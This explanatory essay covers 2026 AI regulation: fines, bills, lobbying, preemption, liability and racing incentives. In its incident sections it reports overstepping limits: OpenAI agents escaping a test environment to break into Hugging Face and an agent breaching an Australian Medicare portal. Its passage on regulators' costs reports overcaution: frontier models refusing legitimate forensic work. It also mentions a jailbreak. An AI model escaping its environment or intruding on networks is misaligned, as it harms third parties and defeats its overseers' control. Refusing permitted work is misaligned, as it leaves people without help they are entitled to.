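California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. New York has the same limits as Illinois, which legislators cut from $10 million and $30 million to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The company in the example takes in $1 million in revenue about every 53 minutes. The EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $300 million.

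A $1 million penalty gives a company little financial reason to wait if a two-week delay would cost it some $400 million in sales. A small fine can still deter a company that fears the publicity of a lawsuit, and fines for several violations can add up.

Regulators also need people who can understand what companies send them. California's reports go to the office that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. New York has created a dedicated office inside its financial regulator and charges the large developers for the office's costs, as bank supervisors often do with banks. The new office can also write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the three laws provides officials with computers for testing models.

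The US government's expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, or 0.1% of the imagined company's revenue. The European Commission counted more than 125 staff in its AI Office in 2025, but their work also includes research policy and promoting the use of AI.

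Computing power may be less of an obstacle than staff and access. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test was cheap to run, but METR's study of Anthropic took weeks of skilled work and needed the company's permission.

### Four cases from 2026

The strongest action by any government came ten days after the executive order and relied on export controls, laws written mainly to keep military and sensitive goods from foreign rivals. A letter from Senator Gillibrand and four other senators describes what happened (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreign employees inside the United States. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.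 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30.

This shows that the US government can stop a model in an afternoon. But the order had no public standard behind it, and the senators had to ask what notice, evidence and appeal a company could expect. It also affected the next release, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme had become voluntary in name only, even though the June order says that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing".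 The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president who can decide in secret who gets early access could abuse that power by giving a new model to only one party's campaign.

Disclosure failed in the Australian case. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance, but the government heard about it only in September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia's data breach law requires notification from the organisation that holds the data, which may not know about the break-in, but not from the developer whose software did it. Californian law would not have ensured that Australia heard sooner either. An intrusion with minor effects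 is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. Even if OpenAI had reported it, the law allows officials to pass reports to state bodies and the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets without being asked to. According to the senators' letter, the models escaped their environment during an internal test and broke into another company's network. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. This happened before any release, when governments see least. OpenAI could argue that no state reporting duty applied, since the senators mention no injuries and damage of $1 billion seems unlikely. The fourth kind of incident might fit if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get out, but escaping through a flaw in the test environment involves no deception. The letter does not mention any government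 using an order, fine or other legal power against OpenAI. Politicians responded by proposing a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

The most recent case concerns research rather than a product. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret, and had told the government. In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Reports mention no legal power behind the request. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order secrecy for a patent application, but a company that keeps its findings to itself has no reason to file one. On December 5, the companies said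 in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the agency also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

The government learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies chose to tell it, while Australia had to wait until September because nobody told it. A voluntary system can work well when a company cooperates, but it gives officials no way of knowing what an uncooperative company has left out.

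### Proposals to test and block models

Amodei's June essay came with a legislative proposal from Anthropic, modelled on the way that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Under the plan, as Amodei describes it, models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo tests in four areas:

- hacking;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

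A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could run them under government inspection. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would confine this power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism. He thinks much stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if models come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

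Unlike an aircraft, which carries no passengers until it is certified, an AI model can do a year's work inside the company before certification. Automated research is dangerous mainly during this internal use. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards and more examination of models before both internal and external use.

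Anthropic has also faced criticism that it has retreated from its own plan. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A new law can have that effect by setting strict conditions on a power that officials have so far used without any.

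Three AI bills pending in Congress in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike a Senate draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September.

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among those who introduced it in July, with duties that increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Independent organisations would verify what developers report. The July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic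 risk (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). That power would have covered every stage of the imagined model's life, including training, but only in an emergency. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under FRONTIER the government has to show that a model is too dangerous. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The company in the example would need approval in July but could still use the model for its own research from April.

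The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, or how much computing power and other resources the developer puts into them, and could require specific levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

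Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, the evaluators would begin work in September 2028, more than a year after the imagined model went on sale. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the evaluators started, there would be no routine testing to show which models to halt.

### The case against more powerful regulators

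Critics of such laws doubt that regulators could use these powers well. Amodei himself gives one version of the argument, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that no central authority can collect it. Similarly, the engineers who trained a model know far more about it than an official who reads their summary, so the official's rules may miss the real danger and still burden everybody.

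If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, then two years after a model just meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, a company could match it with about a ninth of the computation, and none of the three state laws would cover the new model. But a lower threshold would soon catch models that nobody considers dangerous. California's legislators foresaw this and required a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, though the legislature still has to pass them.

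Restrictions can also take useful tools away from people who need them. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it had to use a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the forensic work. The companies had built in those refusals themselves, but a testing regime that penalised hacking ability would give them reason to add more. The five senators fear that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will choose Chinese ones. As evidence, they note that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though the rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched.

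Officials have their own reasons to be too cautious. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, everyone knows whom to blame, but if they block one that would have helped to find a cure, the patients never learn what they missed. Amodei similarly argues that drug regulators assume too readily that new treatments will fail or do harm. He wants them to relax as AI improves medicine, because their rules were made for slower innovation. He wants new regulators to be strict with AI itself, because it brings new problems that emerge very quickly and that nobody has experience of handling. Those regulators could still become too cautious, as he thinks drug regulators have.

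These objections are strongest against detailed rules about how to build a model. They are weaker against giving officials better access to models, because that access would help officials gain the knowledge they lack. The June order also weakens the claim that there would be little regulation without new law. The Commerce Department acted without clear standards, and its secret order cut off every user of two leading models, including the Americans it was meant to protect. The senators propose a public process in which companies would know in advance what evidence counts and how to appeal.

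Private testers might know more than civil servants, and competition could improve their methods. But a tester that depends on developers for its income has reason to be lenient. The July version of FRONTIER would therefore have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifying organisations were still independent of the industry. A similar conflict of interest arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

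## Why elected governments act late

Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI this session, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the government watchdog POGO. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress is slow on most subjects, but legislators have particular reasons to put off rules on AI.

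### Who gains and who pays

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and save each of 250 million adults $80. The country would gain a net $10 billion. Cutting the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $20 million to each company, so a company would come out ahead even if it spent $15 million on lobbyists to do it. The same percentage point is worth 80 cents to each adult. Adults who wrote to a senator would also gain no more from the rule than those who did nothing, so most people leave the work to others.

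Elections also create a timing problem. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, a member of the House of Representatives, who serves a two-year term, has a 96% chance of facing voters before it happens. By then voters may have noticed the cost of safeguards, but they cannot see a disaster that the safeguards prevented. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

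After a disaster, the incentives reverse. Voters know who suffered and want to know who failed to act, so legislators may finally respond. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug safety bill was struggling in Congress in the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. The bill became law that October.

### What the industry spends

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The AI specialists are catching up with older companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million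 and Microsoft about $5 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, including on taxes and government contracts, so they overstate what it spends on AI rules.

More money goes into elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

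Two rival networks dominate this spending: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national standard, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

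By late June, groups favouring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the election, and groups favouring faster innovation had spent $22 million (Fortune, 2026). These figures are inconsistent with the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, made to POGO. Olson's argument still partly holds, because a good deal of the money for regulation also came from an AI company and its chief executive, and relatively little came from the public that regulation would protect.

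### Whether the money changed results

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the industry's opponents of regulation gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supports a moratorium on data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. But Calvin favours regulation, and the $15 million must have helped Bores too.

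After that race, the AI groups became cautious. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most they spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost by more than four points to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

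Committees can improve their record by backing candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculated that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the money spent on those losses came from crypto groups, though, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race.

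The midterm results do not show that AI money drives voters away. Republicans did badly across the country, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were "AI boosters" on its scorecard, but that means little without knowing how many boosters kept their seats. Newsweek also put Democratic-aligned advertising against data centres at $140 million, well above the AI super PACs' total.

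Donations could still affect how members of Congress vote once they are in office, but Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found mostly no clear effect in a 2003 review of about 40 studies. Money could have more effect before the recorded vote, on which bills get a hearing or what those bills leave out. A committee with $100 million can also influence members without spending it, if they fear becoming its next target. White thinks Fairshake depended on that fear and now inspires much less of it.

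### The fight over state laws

The White House and Leading the Future both want federal law to override state AI laws (preemption), and they have a serious argument. A company cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state in effect makes rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no safety law to replace the state laws that preemption would remove.

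In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the bill passed without it.

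President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a statement suggesting that existing federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected each time that neither a president nor the commission has the authority to cancel a state law.

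No court has settled the question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any judge ruled, the governor signed a replacement. The new law is based on telling people when AI is involved, and the privacy group said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The state's legislators had already postponed the original law once, so they might have weakened it even without the lawsuits. Still, a state that doubts it can afford a long court case may give in to a weak legal claim.

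In Congress, advocates of preemption kept reducing their demands. A June draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". July's FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. By November 19 Trahan wanted only "floor preemption", which would replace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones in force. Hashim and colleagues called the absence of stronger preemption from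 all three leading bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The president, his party's leaders in the House and some of the country's richest investors wanted preemption of state laws for a year and a half, but Congress did not pass it. Olson's theory alone would not predict that. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and usually a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, so a determined minority can stop almost anything. The same hurdles also kept Congress from passing any federal safety standard for the companies.

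### Growth that governments rely on

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. Axios reported in November that the upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI build-out. The revision does not show how much of the 4.3% came from AI. Investment figures can also overstate AI's contribution to growth, because statisticians count a company's purchase of foreign-made chips as investment and then subtract it as an import.

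A data centre adds to measured growth during construction, whether or not it ever makes a profit. A president therefore gets credit for the build-out straight away, and a rule that slowed construction could reduce growth within months. In 1982 the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared the market to a prison because businesses that dislike a new rule invest less and hire fewer people, and the government suffers without anybody having to make a threat.

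Share prices react even faster. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the midterms to the change of control in Congress. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but legislators who saw shares fall that far after their party's victory might well hesitate to pass a strict law.

The Trump administration made AI central to its economic case, and in August the president wrote that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Many voters disagreed. National leaders care most about growth figures and share prices, while residents of a county that hosts a data centre may notice their electricity bills first.

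### What voters want

Most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll. In a May Gallup survey reported by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

Public opposition has been more effective against data centres than against fast AI development, as Olson would expect. Residents of a town share the same noise, water supply and power company, and they know whom to blame. A catastrophe caused by a future model could hurt anyone, so no particular group organises against it. A senator who won by attacking data centres has promised lower electricity bills, and can keep that promise without voting for safety tests. But the backlash has made lawmakers less afraid of the industry. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*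 (McDaniel, 2026) found more of them willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly.

States have passed laws that parts of the industry fought, usually after weakening the bills. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later he signed a disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed. New York enacted the RAISE Act but cut its fines, and Leading the Future's campaign against Bores suggests that the group's donors still disliked the result. The White House has also acted since the midterms. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a much shorter deadline than any bill in Congress would set.

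### When companies ask for regulation

Some critics suspect that AI companies ask for regulation to keep rivals out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. When an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, economists call it regulatory capture. Safety tests could protect large companies from competition even if officials were honest. If a test costs $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $30 million may have to give up.

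The state laws fit poorly with the suspicion that regulation protects leading companies from newcomers, because most of their duties fall only on the largest developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that bill focused "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance. The established companies also disagree with one another. If regulation simply protected them from newcomers, OpenAI's president would have as much reason as Anthropic to fund its supporters, but he has funded its opponents. Anthropic could still expect an advantage over its rivals, since it markets itself as the careful company and may already do much of what a new law would require.

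The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October is better evidence of self-interest, but of a different kind. Anthropic's draft asked for less than the FRONTIER Act, whereas a company that wanted costly barriers for its competitors would have asked for more. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and feared that a weak law would forestall a stronger one while Congress was ready to act. Companies can use this strategy without shutting out any competitors, because they only need to persuade legislators that the problem has been dealt with.

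Licensing is more likely to entrench the leading companies. If every release needs approval, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act proposes, companies benefit from having lawyers who know the agency and engineers who have passed the tests before. Officials may also come to rely on the leading companies for expertise, and hope to work for them later. Exempting small developers would help start-ups at first, but each would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Legislators could reduce that cost by funding the tests through a levy on revenue, most of which the largest companies would pay.

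## Why companies build systems they call dangerous

Executives who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe may be sincere even though they keep building it. A company can gain from a project whose risks it understands, because most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Suppose a project earns a company $50 million and carries a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of harm. The company has $1 billion in assets and can lose no more than that, because limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Its expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it goes ahead. Society's expected loss is $200 million. The project leaves society worse off unless customers and others gain at least $150 million on top of what the company earns. The company would need $5 billion in assets for its expected loss to equal its earnings from the project.

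Companies underinvest in precautions for the same reason. A safeguard that cost $20 million and halved the risk would cut society's expected losses by $100 million but the company's by only $5 million. Managers who cared about strangers might pay for it anyway, but their company would then have to compete with a rival that hadn't spent the money.

### Liability and insurance

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when engineers have few agreed standards for it. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the company in the example had unlimited assets, it would face the full $200 million and drop the project. With only $1 billion in assets, it still could not pay the other $19 billion, so the stricter rule would barely change its calculation. The economist Steven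 Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

Compulsory insurance can help. If the law required cover for the whole $20 billion, a fair premium would be about $200 million, and the company would have to make the project safer or give it up. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company's work and charge less for good safeguards. The safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by about $100 million, five times its cost.

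But insurers have limited capital too. They can cover house fires because few houses burn on the same day and they have decades of records. A fault in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers have no records of catastrophes of this kind because none has happened yet. If insurers would cover only $2 billion of harm, the premium would drop to about $20 million and the project would be profitable again.

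Japan's nuclear industry shows what happens beyond that limit. Japanese law made plant operators strictly liable without a cap, but required them to arrange cover of only 120 billion yen per site. In 2016 the government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times as much. The operator could not pay, so the state had to finance the compensation and take control of the company.

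Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making companies pay extra for small accidents that could have been catastrophes. If the project in the example also had a 40% chance of a minor accident, and courts charged $500 million each time, the company's expected cost would be $200 million and it could afford the bill. The proposal works only for dangers that cause such accidents first, so it would not help with an AI that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

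### A model of the race

Limited liability cannot be the whole explanation, because a company may cut corners even if it would suffer as much as anyone from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of how this happens.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

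Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

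This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When μ is at least e × n, the teams take every precaution. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
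| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams nearly always does. A large μ generally lowers it, because skill then decides the winner and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The exception to the effect of adding teams is when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

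More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The harmful information in the model is about capability. Many disclosure rules try to reveal precautions, which teams in the model cannot check, so this result may not apply to laws that make companies publish test results.

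Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything, an extreme case of first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching a technology before rivals. All teams are equally hostile to one another, know the true odds and choose their level of precaution only once. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and precautions never make a product better. Real AI companies release models every few months, sell to many of the same customers and can cause accidents at any stage, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Customers may also prefer a safer product, such as a model that doesn't delete files by mistake. The paper's percentages are therefore not forecasts. Its analysis does show that a race can be dangerous even when no team is malicious or foolish, and that merging teams or building trust between them could make it safer. It doesn't settle whether rivals could agree to slow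 down.

### The money behind the race

Anthropic's stock market flotation filings show in detail what a leading AI company has to earn. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power bought at short notice. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

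Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could therefore afford a slow year but hardly a slow decade, especially since the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

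On November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares closed 17% higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, or about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect fast growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the first filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei nonetheless wants the law to limit recursive self-improvement.

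### What the law asks of directors

US securities law does not require listed companies to maximise each quarter's earnings, although people often say they have to put profit first. It requires them to publish their accounts and main risks and not to mislead investors. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest. The board of an ordinary company could delay a model for six months because an accident would ruin the business. Its legal position would be weaker if it openly gave up shareholders' returns permanently to protect strangers.

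A public benefit corporation has more freedom here. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors may hold back a dangerous model, but this duty does not require them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors struck the balance, not the people whom the model might hurt.

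Outside shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's board either. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So if Anthropic hurries, its directors cannot say that the law or a shareholder revolt forced them to. Markets still put pressure on them, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the flotation that some investors might pay less for a company with public obligations.

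### If AI investment falls

Other companies are counting on income from Anthropic's spending commitments, and some borrow against it. Imagine a data centre that cost $10 billion, $7 billion of it borrowed. If its main tenant stops paying and the next one pays half the rent, the data centre might be worth $5 billion. The owners would lose their $3 billion, and the lenders would lose $2 billion. A lender that seizes an office block can wait for prices to recover, but AI chips lose value as newer ones come out.

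The spread of the damage would depend on who had lent the money. When technology shares crashed in 2000, shareholders took most of the losses, and the American recession that followed was mild. In 2008 the losses hit banks that had borrowed heavily, so they cut lending and the recession was far worse. Some AI investors could cut back without defaulting, because they pay for data centres out of profits from older businesses. Pension funds and households that own technology shares would still lose wealth and might spend less.

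A crash might slow AI development, but it could also make a struggling company more reckless. If the assets of the company in the opening example fell from $1 billion to $100 million, its expected loss from the dangerous project would fall from $10 million to $1 million. A government that feared a crash might also rescue the largest developers. If lenders expected a rescue, they would charge less for risky loans, and taxpayers would bear another cost that the companies could ignore.

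### Promises that companies make to themselves

Companies can try to commit to safeguards in advance. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The early versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one reason an executive gave *TIME*, that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety for the same reason.

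The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies more on public reporting. The company publishes reports on catastrophic risk, with some redactions, and aims to have independent experts review them. An honest report can embarrass a company into acting, but cannot force it to act.

The policy faced a test in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that filing with the company's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. The report says that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Under the old kind of policy, crossing a threshold could have stopped training, but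 this time the flotation went ahead nine days later.

On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. This is evidence that a company under heavy financial pressure will sometimes give up sales for safety, and Anthropic did so without waiting for its rivals. But the company chose the length of the delay and would judge its own progress. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, which by itself leaves a developer free to use a model in its own research. Amodei did propose speed limits on recursive self-improvement in an essay also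 published on November 30. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

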